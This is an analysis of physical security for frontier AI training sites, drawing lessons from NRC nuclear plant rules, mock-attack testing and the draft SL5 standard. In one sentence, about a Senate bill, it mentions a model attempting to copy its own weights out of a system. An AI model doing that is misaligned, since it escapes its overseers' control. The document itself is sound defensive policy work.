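The nuclear arrangement works best when an attack is obvious, because alarms go off, the guards respond and the licensee calls for help. A foreign intelligence service that wants to copy model weights will try to avoid detection. The government can't help if nobody notices the theft, and the company is in the best position to notice because it runs the computers and employs the staff. If AI rules excused companies from defending against foreign governments, as section 50.13 excuses reactor licensees, they would remove the first line of defense against the most important group of thieves.

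But the company can't do everything alone. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private background checks can be good enough against such an attacker, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise think that some measures at the two highest levels may be impossible without government help. A sensible division would make the company responsible for its buildings, computers and access rules, and have the government warn it about foreign operations and help check staff.

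For military attack, by contrast, the NRC's treatment of aircraft is a good model. The armed forces are responsible for shooting down drones or missiles, but the company can still limit the loss, for instance by planning how to continue its work after part of the site is destroyed. A DBT for training sites would therefore need at least two upper limits on the attacker's strength, with a much higher limit for theft than for armed assault. Writing it would also require access to intelligence, so in practice a government agency would have to do it.

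### Starting from losses

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, recommend first deciding what the site is for and which losses are unacceptable. They regard starting with threats and adding technical controls as tactics, useful mainly for assessing an existing design. Their approach draws on STPA, a safety engineering method for finding how a system's controls could fail and allow a loss.

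Comer and Young applied the method to an AI data center in three steps, which they repeated until the design was good enough. First, they listed what the site had to do and sketched a generic design. Second, they removed every step and feature the site didn't need. Third, they defined how each remaining part that controls something must behave and which constraints it must obey. The resulting site runs fixed software on custom equipment, has no network connection and few people on site, and restricts what may physically enter. Its users have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside".

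This is a good way to find unnecessary features, which can be removed instead of defended. A threat-first review can easily miss these because it tends to take the existing design for granted. Comer and Young also say the method lets executives agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months, but their slides include no data for that comparison and no test of the finished design.

The method still needs a DBT. Comer and Young set out to protect the site from a hostile state, and an engineer can't work out how strong a wall has to be from a list of losses alone. Nuclear plants already use both ideas, since they start from a loss to identify target sets and use the DBT to determine how well to defend them.

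The stricter design also limits what a site can be used for. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes similar restrictions for SL5 sites that run finished models (inference). According to the paper, companies could build such sites today with proven technology. But it recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because of the fixed software, limited connections and restricted access. Training would be harder to do at such a site because researchers keep changing their code and bringing in new data.

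### The NRC's 2026 proposal

The NRC is moving in a similar direction. Under the rule it proposed in June 2026, power plants would still have to protect against the DBT in section 73.1. The rule would mainly change what plants must prevent and how much protection is enough.

One change replaces "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" in several security rules. The new wording by itself will probably change little. The Commission decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean practically the same thing and that security rules should not demand zero risk. In its report to Congress on 2025, the NRC already used "reasonable assurance" for protection against the DBT.

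The proposal's new objective matters more. Plants currently have to prevent significant core damage and sabotage of used fuel. Under the proposal, they would instead have to prevent any release of radioactive material that would cause radiation doses above set limits. Existing plants could comply by continuing as they do now. The change is more useful for new designs, some of which have no conventional core to damage.

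Plants that choose the new objective would then look for "achievable target sets". A target set counts as achievable if the DBT attacker could disable it, if nobody could repair the situation before the release exceeded the dose limits, and if the excessive release would then be irreversible. The result determines how much of the main physical security rule applies:

- If there are no achievable target sets, even without counting on guards, alarms or operators, the plant is exempt from the rest of the rule. Separate requirements, such as those on cybersecurity and staff access, still apply where relevant.
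- If there are none only because of guards, alarms or operators, the plant must follow the parts of the rule that apply to it and make sure those measures work when needed.
- If there are any, the plant must follow the whole rule.

The proposal would reward companies for designing reactors that are hard to turn into a public danger. It would also make mistakes in the DBT more serious. Today, if the NRC underestimates the attacker, a plant may have too few guards. Under the proposal, the same mistake could help exempt a plant from having an armed response.

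The proposal would also shift some security work to the state by removing the minimum of ten armed responders and letting plants rely partly or wholly on police or other armed responders from outside. Plants that rely entirely on outside responders would first need the Commission's approval. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and other matters, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. The comment period closed on 27 July, and the rule was probably still a proposal in late October.

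A training site could use the idea of achievable target sets to plan against sabotage, but the idea would be much less useful against theft. After an attack on a reactor, operators may still have time to cool the fuel and prevent a release. Once a thief has a usable copy of the weights, the company has no comparable way to undo the loss.

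## What do the first security standards for AI sites require?

The SL5 Standard, a draft by Thiergart and colleagues, has the most detailed building rules for frontier AI sites. Under these rules, a company would keep its most valuable models in sealed, shielded rooms like those where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. The draft has no rules on armed responders or mock attacks, and no company has to follow it. US law also calls for physical security at AI companies, but only for AI that the Pentagon buys.

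### Why the SL5 draft starts with buildings

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. Its participants include AI company executives, national security officials, data center operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) put the group at around 40 people. By the time of the version 0.1 draft, its technical side alone had 100.

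The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. A shielded building takes far longer than six months to construct, so the first version contains only measures that take years to prepare. Chipmakers also need long notice, because they have to include the required security features before a design goes to the factory. IAPS also argues for starting early, because security features are simpler and cheaper to include in a new data center than to add later.

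This reasoning is sound, but the schedule may be too slow. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that the work needed to happen within one to two years and was probably already three years late. A recruitment page for her team, MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, also says companies will need the technology within one to two years. If so, some companies will need SL5 before they can finish a new building, and will have to improve their existing sites.

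Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an "overlay" on NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalog of security measures that many high-security organizations already use. For each measure they selected, they quote NIST's text and add what an SL5 site must do. The NIST requirement stays in force, and companies that already follow the catalog can see what the standard adds. FAI had recommended the same approach a month earlier.

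### Sealed rooms and stray signals

The draft divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone is an area where people or machines may process or store protected information, such as the weights of the company's most capable models. Any computer with network access to that information must be in a Red Zone. A Black Zone has no network path to the information, though it may be in the same building as a Red Zone.

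Red Zones can also be located away from the training site. A researcher in a San Francisco office who needs access would have to work in one there. Thiergart justified this in her talk by saying that hardly any frontier engineers would agree to move to the desert to be near the machines. This lets the company keep its staff, but it has to build and protect sealed rooms in several cities.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a continuous barrier, including where pipes, cables and air ducts pass through. The barrier must also block enough sound to prevent eavesdropping. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must be shielded and impossible to open. Every entrance must have a vestibule with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person following the first, and entry must require more than one proof of identity. At least two authorized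 people must be present in a Red Zone at all times.

The company may add fences, controlled areas and checks at the building's entrance around the Red Zone, which make it more likely that someone notices an intruder early. A nuclear plant has similar nested areas, but the NRC specifies the outer ones, while the draft gives only examples and expects the company to consider them when choosing a site and planning its layout.

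The rules on stray signals have less in common with nuclear security. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves and draws varying amounts of power, and both can reveal something about the information inside it. The US government calls protection against this TEMPEST. A Red Zone must have radio shielding and a power supply that hides variations in power use, and all its equipment must be wired. Systems that process the protected models also need shielded racks, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, across a wide range of frequencies.

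Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, and the answer could affect the cost considerably. The draft differs most clearly from ordinary practice in its shielding requirements. FAI found that, outside classified settings, current data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against stray signals.

Cables that carry traffic from the most sensitive systems out of a Red Zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduits. The intelligence rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft extends it to encrypted traffic.

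Alarms must cover every entry point, and motion sensors must cover the space inside. Someone has to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the room has "open storage", meaning that secret material is accessible outside locked containers. The limit is 15 minutes for "closed storage", where staff lock everything in approved containers before they leave. These categories suit documents better than computers. A working cluster holds the weights in the memory of thousands of chips. That seems closer to open storage, which would imply the 5-minute limit, but the draft does not assign clusters to either category.

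### Rules borrowed from intelligence agencies

Most of these requirements come from the US rules for SCIFs, which are rooms or buildings constructed to intelligence standards for handling highly classified information. The main directive, ICD 705, dates from 2010, and the test standard for stray signals dates from 1992. To apply the rules to a private company, Thiergart and colleagues replaced classified information with the company's protected models and secrets, a government clearance with the company's own top staff tier, and the government official who approves the facility with the company's chief security officer or site security manager.

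SCIF rules are a better starting point than nuclear rules for preventing theft of weights. SCIFs are designed to stop foreign intelligence services from copying information unnoticed, including by intercepting radio signals, which a fence and a guard force would not block. SCIF rules are less useful against sabotage, because an attacker can stop a training run without entering the sealed room if the power and cooling are outside it.

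A training site is also far larger than the rooms most people associate with a SCIF, uses a great deal of power and needs constant cooling. Thiergart and colleagues expect that SL5 may require an updated ICD 705 and extra rules for AI data centers. Their team is now working on a version that MATS calls "AI705".

Several of the questions the standards leave open are about construction, including whether the systems with direct access to weights need their own rack, room or building, and how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. This weakens the case for starting with buildings now, because a company would have to guess the answers, and a wrong guess about whether it needs a separate building would be expensive to correct.

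Another open question, which Thiergart and colleagues raise in the draft's appendix, is whether self-approval "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation". There is good reason to doubt it. IAPS points out that some of the harm from a breach falls on national security and on other companies, so AI companies are likely to spend too little on preventing one. A security chief who refuses to approve a site also delays the employer's most important project. Some would refuse anyway, but the draft doesn't provide for an outside body to support them.

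### What the draft leaves out

Comparing the draft with the rules for a US nuclear power plant shows how much of the nuclear model is missing.

| | Nuclear power plant | AI site under the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Usually at least two around vital equipment | A fully enclosed Red Zone, with outer layers left to the company |
| Response to an alarm | Fast enough to stop the attacker described by the NRC | Within 5 or 15 minutes |
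| Responders | At least ten armed responders inside the protected area | Not specified |
| Mock attacks | Force-on-force exercises | None |
| Approval | The NRC reviews the security plans and inspects the site | The company's own chief security officer or site security manager |

The draft mentions guards only once, in a passage quoted from NIST, as people who might operate the doors of a vestibule. It doesn't specify how many people should answer an alarm, whether they should be armed or what they should do on arrival. Of the four functions that a nuclear licensee must maintain, the draft covers detection well, interdiction only partly and neutralizing an attacker not at all.

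The draft takes its response times of 5 and 15 minutes from the SCIF rules. It doesn't link them, as a nuclear plant would, to how long the barriers would delay an attacker. A fixed time is easy to check, but responders could meet it and still arrive after the damage was done.

The standards give testing slightly more attention than guards. One of the quoted NIST measures requires companies to test, at intervals they choose, whether information can leave their systems. The overlay keeps this requirement. NIST's text also mentions penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into computer systems, as one possible way to check suppliers' products. Neither kind of test would cover the people and barriers protecting the building.

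Some of the omissions are reasonable in a first version that covers only preparations that take a long time, since a company can hire guards much faster than it can build a shielded hall. Later versions will add many more requirements, and according to MATS the team is also developing ways to test SL5 sites by staging attacks on them. But a guard force affects the design of a building, because responders need somewhere to wait and a quick route to the alarm. Leaving guards out of the version about construction could mean changing the building later.

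### Narrower standards and designs

FAI explains why AI companies might want a new standard. It compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It concluded that the standards work well for the systems they were written for, but that none was designed for AI training. For example, it found that they don't adequately cover checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model. Companies must therefore either treat a training site like any other data center or invent their own rules.

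IAPS had reached a similar conclusion with input from 21 experts, but it recommended starting with a baseline of current good practice, followed by stricter levels that could stop advanced states. Governments could then use the standard when buying AI services or approving chip exports, and companies could show it to investors and insurers. The SL5 Task Force started with the top level because it takes longest to prepare for. That is sensible for the few companies that may need SL5, but it leaves ordinary AI data centers without the baseline that IAPS asked for.

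Several other documents from 2026 cover parts of the problem. One is RAND's design for inference sites, which is stricter than the SL5 draft in some ways. It relies on data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. The SL5 draft leaves more room for research because it lets staff run experimental code outside the areas that hold the weights. RAND recommends that companies and governments begin detailed design and prototypes, but its proposal has no legal force.

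The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) offers broad physical security guidance for all kinds of data centers, beginning with the choice of site. The association's members would benefit if data centers bought more protection. In Europe, the standards body ETSI has published TS 104 033, a specification for the computing platforms that run AI. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the specification covers the platform's components, interfaces and security functions. It is therefore closer to computer security than to protecting a building.

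### European law and company promises

The European Union imposes a more general legal duty than the United States. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders, but companies otherwise have considerable freedom in choosing which attackers to plan for.

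Developers' own promises have been fairly general. Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025 listed physical security among the expected protections for its weights, alongside encryption and limits on access. It aimed to stop attackers such as criminal groups and corporate spies, but not the most sophisticated state operations. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year used RAND's security levels to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. A recommended level helps readers compare companies, but it gives little detail about walls, guards or alarms.

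In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 or becoming solid at SL3, that a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. She based this estimate on her own contact with the companies because none of the information was public, and the estimate is now a year and a half old. Even so, it suggests that SL5 would have been a very large step for any of them.

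The company staff who helped with the SL5 draft don't necessarily endorse all of it, but according to MATS, the team is now building a prototype SL5 data center with frontier AI companies. A prototype would show whether researchers can work productively under these restrictions, and would be much better evidence than a general promise. But helping to build one does not commit a company to protecting its real training sites in the same way.

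### What the US government has asked for

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST's draft by Guo and Tomlinson followed a year later and was open for public comment until 25 September 2026. It leaves the building, staff and supply chain to a related project.

The NIST draft mainly analyzes threats. It describes 14 threats and challenges, such as insiders and tampering with hardware before delivery, and gives six groups of basic recommendations. One recommendation is to require a person's approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into use. The draft also divides a data center into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management, but these are functions of the computer system and don't correspond to the physical zones of the SL5 draft or a nuclear plant.

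The two drafts also differ on training across several sites, which the SL5 draft might make infeasible. Guo and Tomlinson treat it as an established practice with added risks, and cite Microsoft, which links data centers in different places so they can train a model together. A company that already trains this way would have to change how it trains, as well as how it protects its buildings, to meet the SL5 draft.

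Congress has gone further than NIST by ordering binding rules. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, became law on 18 December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires, including the weights, training data and methods behind a model. The Pentagon must then make its contractors follow the framework. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

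Section 1513 could change how some training sites operate, because it covers companies that develop or store AI for the Pentagon as well as those that run it. A company without such a contract has no duty under the section. The section focuses much more on computers than on buildings. It lists seven subjects that the framework must cover, including insiders, supply chains and theft, but none is specifically about barriers, guards or responding to an intruder. The Pentagon may add these, since the list is not exhaustive.

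Unlike the NRC, the Pentagon must consider cost when it sets these requirements, and must specifically weigh any slowdown in AI development against the security benefits. This could keep out requirements that achieve little. It could also give contractors an argument against almost any expensive measure, and sealed, shielded buildings would be among the most expensive.

The law sets no deadline for completing the framework. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the Pentagon only had to update Congress on its progress by 16 June 2026. That update would not bind any contractor. The firm also notes that the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity program for contractors, which the framework must extend, began with the defense act for fiscal year 2020 and was not final until autumn 2025. If the AI framework takes about as long, it will not be finished until after 2029, the later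 of the SL5 Task Force's target years.

Section 1512 of the same act requires a review of how the Pentagon secures its AI systems. The findings were due on 31 August 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The review must identify gaps and recommend any extra powers or money the department needs, so it could lead to stricter rules.

The White House has mostly favored voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary regime for the most advanced models, and a presidential memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, called for better security in collaboration with private companies, according to the legal news site Mondaq. In the same month, the American Security Project, a think tank, went further in *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), calling for federal baselines for cybersecurity and physical security and for AI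 data centers to become the 17th sector of US critical infrastructure.

Newer proposals in Congress focus more on incidents than on buildings. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would count the theft of model weights as a "covered incident" for companies that supply frontier AI to the Pentagon. The definition includes attempted theft and attempts by a model to copy its own weights out of a system. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a subcommittee draft for the next defense act, proposes a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Such reports would give the government better evidence of how often thefts happen, which it would need to decide how strict a physical standard should be.

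## Can mock attacks show whether a training site is secure?

A mock attack can show whether a site's guards, alarms and barriers work together against intruders. It is a poor test of whether someone could quietly copy the model weights. Even a well-run exercise reveals little about one site unless testers repeat it many times. The NRC has run mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, at US nuclear plants since 1991, and their public record shows what such tests find and how they fail. In April 2026 the agency decided to stop running them itself after 2028.

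### How an inspection worked in 2025

Each nuclear power plant and each of the two Category I fuel factories had a force-on-force inspection every three years. According to the NRC, the inspection had two phases and normally included two exercises.

In the first phase, inspectors toured the site and studied how many defenders it had, where they would stand and what they were supposed to do. They then ran tabletop drills, in which people talk through a series of attacks using a model of the site, and discussed what the police and emergency services would do. The inspectors used what they had learned, along with advice from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command, to write scenarios that would test possible weaknesses.

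According to a background paper by NRC staff, the inspectors then gave the scenarios to the mock adversary force, which turned them into detailed plans and rehearsed during the two weeks between the site visits. The licensee also received the plans, because it had to prepare instructions for the controllers, who act as referees. It could object to anything it considered unrealistic or stronger than the DBT. Some of the licensee's staff therefore knew the attack plans in advance, and the test was fair only if they didn't tell the guards.

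In the second phase, the mock attackers tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment that its loss would damage the reactor core or the used fuel. Everyone used laser equipment and blanks instead of live weapons. The licensee needed two guard forces, one to fight the mock attackers and another to protect the plant from real ones. At the fuel factories, the inspections also tested whether guards could prevent the theft of nuclear material.

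The inspectors then chose one of four results:

- Effective: the guards protected the target set that the attackers were trying to disable.
- Marginal: the attackers disabled part of the target set before the guards stopped them.
- Ineffective: the attackers disabled all of it.
- Indeterminate: something went wrong with the exercise itself, so the inspectors could not judge the result.

### Recent results

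The NRC held 33 exercises in 2025, and 30 were effective. It canceled three more, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in government funding. The 2024 figures come from the previous edition of the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 19 | 18 |
| Exercises held | 38 | 33 |
| Effective | 34 | 30 |
| Marginal | 0 | 1 |
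| Indeterminate | 4 | 0 |
| Ineffective | 0 | 2 |
| Canceled | 0 | 3 |

From 2018 to 2025 the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year. It rated the finding from each one Green, meaning "very low" security significance, even though the mock attackers had disabled enough to cause serious damage. Each plant had to correct the problem, but anyone who looked only at the color ratings would not learn that the defense had failed.

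The exercises also reveal problems that don't decide who wins. Force-on-force inspections at power plants led to five findings in 2025, more than the number of failed exercises. In other years, inspectors noticed that guards needed to move and identify targets differently to avoid shooting each other. The NRC staff wrote that even after two decades of testing, exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in written plans. A training site whose security consists mainly of written plans would probably have more of these weaknesses.

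### Failures before 2001

Plants did much worse in the 1990s. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that the NRC had tested 57 of 68 plants by 1998, and that 27 of those tested (47 percent) had failed to stop the mock attackers from reaching their goal. Edwin Lyman is director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized the agency.

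The NRC canceled the program that year. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998) described the decision as part of a cost-cutting reorganization, while Lyman blames pressure from an industry embarrassed by the results. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed an internal objection, and other dissenting staff told the press. The NRC restored the program after the dispute became public.

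In *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) later reviewed the reports on all 80 evaluations from 1991 to 2001. It found that 45 of the plants had prepared by adding guards, barriers or defensive positions, or by giving guards extra training. Ten of these (22 percent) lost at least one exercise, compared with 19 of the 35 (54 percent) that relied only on the defenses in their security plans. Together, that makes 29 failures in 80 evaluations, a lower rate than Lyman's, but the two counts cover different periods and may define failure differently.

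The gap between 22 and 54 percent is the most useful result from this period, because it suggests that many plants passed with defenses they didn't normally have. An NRC official told the auditors that plants in 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used more guards than their security plans required, 80 percent more on average, and that the written reports had missed most of these cases. Some of the 35 "unprepared" plants may therefore have had extra guards too, so the gap may understate the problem. Plants could remove the additions afterwards, since the NRC could enforce only what was in the security plan.

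The tests were also too easy in other ways. Licensees often used off-duty guards and managers as attackers, few of whom had been trained to attack. Most participants carried rubber guns, and in one exercise the controllers could not tell who had fired or who had been hit. The NRC also never tested sites against an attacker at the full strength of the DBT. The official in charge told the auditors that such an attacker would have won too often, and that this might have led to the program's elimination. An AI company's security team might have the same reason to make its tests easier if it could lose its budget over failures.

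The Department of Energy already did several of these things better at its nuclear weapons sites. It required exercises every year, used a trained team of attackers and usually laser equipment, and often tested guards against threats greater than the DBT. Any improvements a site made to its defenses for an exercise became a permanent part of its security plan.

The NRC redesigned its mock attack program after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2005 Congress required exercises at least every three years. Lyman acknowledges that security has improved significantly since the 1990s, but he estimates that 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. The NRC counted eight ineffective exercises in eight years, which fits the bottom of that range if it inspected about as many sites in the earlier years as in 2024 and 2025.

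### What two exercises reveal about one site

Suppose a site's defense fails one time in ten. If the two exercises in a three-year cycle are independent, the site has an 81 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of passing both. Even a defense that fails half the time would have a 25 percent chance of passing both.

Ruling out a weak defense takes many more tests. A site that fails one time in ten has about a 5 percent chance of passing 29 exercises in a row. At two exercises every three years, that many would take more than 40 years, and by then the guards, the equipment and probably the attackers would have changed.

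The record is more informative about the sites as a group. In 2024 and 2025 the NRC held 71 exercises and judged two ineffective. If each exercise had a one in ten chance of failing, about seven would have failed, so the average chance was probably lower. But an average doesn't show which sites are weak. It would also be harder to estimate for AI, because there are far fewer frontier training sites than nuclear plants.

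This arithmetic wrongly treats exercises as random samples. Inspectors choose scenarios to find weaknesses, so a pass should count for more than a pass against a randomly chosen attack. But two exercises with the same guards and planning blind spots are not fully independent, so the second may add little. The result also applies only to the kind of attack the inspectors tried.

A training site could partly solve this problem by testing each part of its security separately. A company can check an alarm, a door or the guards' response time dozens of times in a month, which would give it much better statistics than a full exercise every year or two. It would still need some full exercises, because parts that pass their own tests can fail when they have to work together.

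### Notice, tip-offs and conflicts of interest

The NRC has to give a site advance notice of a mock attack, which a real attacker would not do. Before 2001 it gave plants up to 12 months' notice, which allowed them to add the extra guards and barriers that the auditors found. By 2012 it contacted them about six weeks ahead to reserve a date, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012*. The group accepted that some notice was necessary because the plant has to find a second guard force. Notice does less harm if the site can't strengthen its defenses for the exercise, and in November 2000 the NRC stopped plants from adding guards, barriers or defensive positions for one.

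Telling the guards what the attackers will do is much more damaging. The Energy Department has had trouble keeping its scenarios secret, even though it has the stricter exercise program. In 2004 its inspector general reported that guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks before a test in June 2003. The inspector general considered the results unreliable, and also heard accounts of similar cheating going back to the 1980s.

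The choice of attackers has also caused suspicion. When the NRC introduced its redesigned program in 2004, the trade association NEI hired the security company Wackenhut to provide the mock attackers. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the country's nuclear plants, so it could be on both sides of an exercise. Its attackers would then have a commercial reason to lose, or at least not to embarrass their colleagues. That doesn't prove they held back, but a test should not depend on people acting against their employer's interests.

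The industry still manages the mock attackers. NEI runs one team, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra run another. According to the NRC staff paper, the NRC guards against conflicts of interest in three ways. It uses attackers who are independent of the site and supervised by NRC inspectors and special operations advisers, it provides standardized laser equipment, and it writes the scenarios itself. The paper adds that exercises run by licensees use none of these safeguards.

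### The 2026 overhaul

The NRC has been reducing its role in mock attacks for more than a decade. It cut the exercises it ran per inspection from three to two around 2014, and then to one in January 2026, when it also began inspecting a licensee-run exercise more closely.

In February 2026 the staff asked the commissioners to reverse part of this. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed two NRC exercises in a single visit and no inspection of the licensee's own exercise. The staff warned that a single exercise might end quickly, involve few guards, test only one line of attack, or go wrong and have to be repeated. The results for 2024 support the last concern, since 4 of the 38 exercises that year were indeterminate. With one exercise per visit, a similar rate would leave about one site in ten without a usable result.

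The commissioners chose otherwise in their decision of 2 April, which the agency's secretary issued as *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026). The decision keeps one NRC exercise per inspection, along with the inspection of a licensee-run exercise, until the current cycle ends in 2028. After that, the NRC will only observe a single exercise that the licensee conducts. The staff must present a plan for the change by June 2028 and adjust oversight promptly if security gets significantly worse.

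Several changes come sooner. Licensees can now choose to write the exercise scenario themselves, but the NRC chooses the target sets and main conditions and must approve the scenario. The industry is also developing a scoring system, which the NRC will evaluate, to limit how many of the DBT's features an exercise can combine. *Security Baseline Inspection Program Changes* (Bream, 2026) gives July 2026 as the start date for the revised inspections and January 2027 as the tentative date for the scoring system. The NRC also plans to stop acting out some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly and to assess them in other ways.

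The agency is also dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", and a lost exercise will no longer count as a violation by itself. The staff expected that, as a result, the annual report to Congress would no longer include formal results. If so, 2025 will be the last full year for which the public can calculate a failure rate, and it will be much harder to tell whether the new system works.

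### The case for the change

The NRC says its revised security inspections will use about half the resources they used to. Its fact sheet, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), cites 25 years of experience, a 2024 law and a presidential order on reforming the agency. The minimum for force-on-force alone is 112 to 180 inspection hours per cycle by Bream's figures, compared with the nominal 393 hours King lists for the old inspection.

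Jeremy Groom, then acting head of the NRC's reactor office, gave a different kind of reason in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said involving licensees would make scenarios more realistic because they know their plants better than the NRC does. He also thought both sides would learn more once they stopped worrying about who had won. His argument has some merit, since the staff had seen disputes over scenario planning, and a licensee that fears a bad result has a reason to argue about the rules instead of looking for weaknesses.

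The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) had asked for the change on the industry's behalf in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025). NEI argued that plants already hold their own exercises, which the NRC evaluates, so a separate NRC exercise duplicates work and temporarily doubles the security staff a plant needs. It said NRC oversight and independent attacking teams would keep the tests rigorous and find the same weaknesses. This would be a good answer if the independent teams were guaranteed, but in its decision the Commission describes "moving away from" the mock attackers and laser equipment that the NRC now provides, and leaves their replacement to the 2028 plan.

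The equipment used in mock attacks matters. NRC staff had already studied whether licensees could use their own laser gear in NRC exercises, and found that it varied too much in safety and capability. In 2018 NEI itself preferred to keep using the NRC's gear.

### Lyman's objection

Lyman thinks the new exercises will be staged. In the Union of Concerned Scientists statement *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he compared them to "a professional wrestling match" that the NRC could only watch. He says the conflict of interest violates the law Congress passed in 2005, and he points out that the NRC's own staff had not offered the commissioners this option.

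The industry had proposed much the same arrangement before 2001. Orrik, who had led the earlier tests, called it "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". According to Lyman, the NRC was about to adopt it when the September 11 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular.

The law is less clear than either side suggests about whether the NRC must run the exercises itself. Under the law, the Commission "shall conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises, and it must reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results. The law doesn't specify who must run the exercises, and it lets the Commission decide which safeguards are "necessary and appropriate". NEI can therefore argue that observing and evaluating a licensee's exercise is enough. The NRC's lawyers did not object to the staff's proposal, but that proposal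 kept the NRC in charge of the exercises. The 2028 plan will have to explain how the new exercises satisfy the law.

Lyman's practical argument is stronger. Before 2001, plants strengthened their defenses for the test, used untrained attackers and faced less than the full threat, even though the NRC was in charge. A licensee that runs its own exercise has more opportunities to make it easy and a stronger reason to do so. Observers may notice attackers who aren't trying, but they are less likely to notice that a harder scenario was left out. The change could still work if the 2028 plan keeps an independent attacking force, standard equipment and NRC control over the scenario, but without them the public could learn very little from a good result.

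### What would count as winning at a training site?

A mock attack on a nuclear plant has a clear winner because the NRC has defined in advance what counts as a loss. An AI company would have to write its own definition for each of the three harms to a training site.

Defeat is easiest to define for sabotage. Hardware fails every day in a large cluster, so the loss of a few machines can't count as defeat. The company could instead define it as a stoppage longer than it can tolerate, or as the loss of every checkpoint of a training run. Its engineers could then work out which combinations of equipment the guards have to protect, and the controllers could judge the exercise much as they do at a reactor.

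Theft is harder to test. The fuel factories are the natural model because their inspections include simulated theft. Guards there can still win after a thief has picked up the material if they stop the thief from leaving, and the site can check afterwards whether anything is missing. But a thief could take a copy of the weights and leave the original in place, so nothing would be missing. The defenders should therefore win only if no usable copy leaves the site and the company can show that none did. A company could run this test with a dummy file to avoid exposing the real weights.

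Mock attacks are nearly useless for testing defenses against tampering, because the harm may not show for weeks or months. An exercise could show whether someone reached a machine without permission, but finding out whether anyone had changed the model or its data would require a careful check of both.

### What a test could show, and what it would miss

The SL5 draft doesn't link its response times to how long the barriers would hold. An exercise at a real building would measure both. It would also show whether the guards know what to do when they arrive, whether the people watching the alarms give them the right information, and how the company and the police would divide the work. If the guards are unarmed, the exercise could test whether they detect the intruders and delay them until the police arrive.

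Mock attacks would be expensive. The company would need a second guard force during the exercise, as nuclear plants do. It would also have to avoid interrupting a training run that costs a great deal per day, which it could do by simulating the damage, as nuclear plants do.

The bigger limitation is that the most important thieves may never meet a guard. An attacker in RAND's strongest class could spend years trying to take the weights unnoticed, which a team that tests the doors for a few days can't imitate. Such a team also can't show whether the company would notice an employee misusing legitimate access over several months. A scenario can assume that an insider helps the attackers, but then it tests how the guards cope, not whether anyone would have discovered the insider.

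Exercises modeled on the NRC's would also leave out drone strikes like those in the Gulf, because they test only attacks within the design basis threat (DBT). A site could pass every exercise and still be vulnerable to the two attackers that matter most for frontier AI, a patient intelligence service and a foreign military. Executives or officials may then mistake a pass for proof that the whole site is secure.

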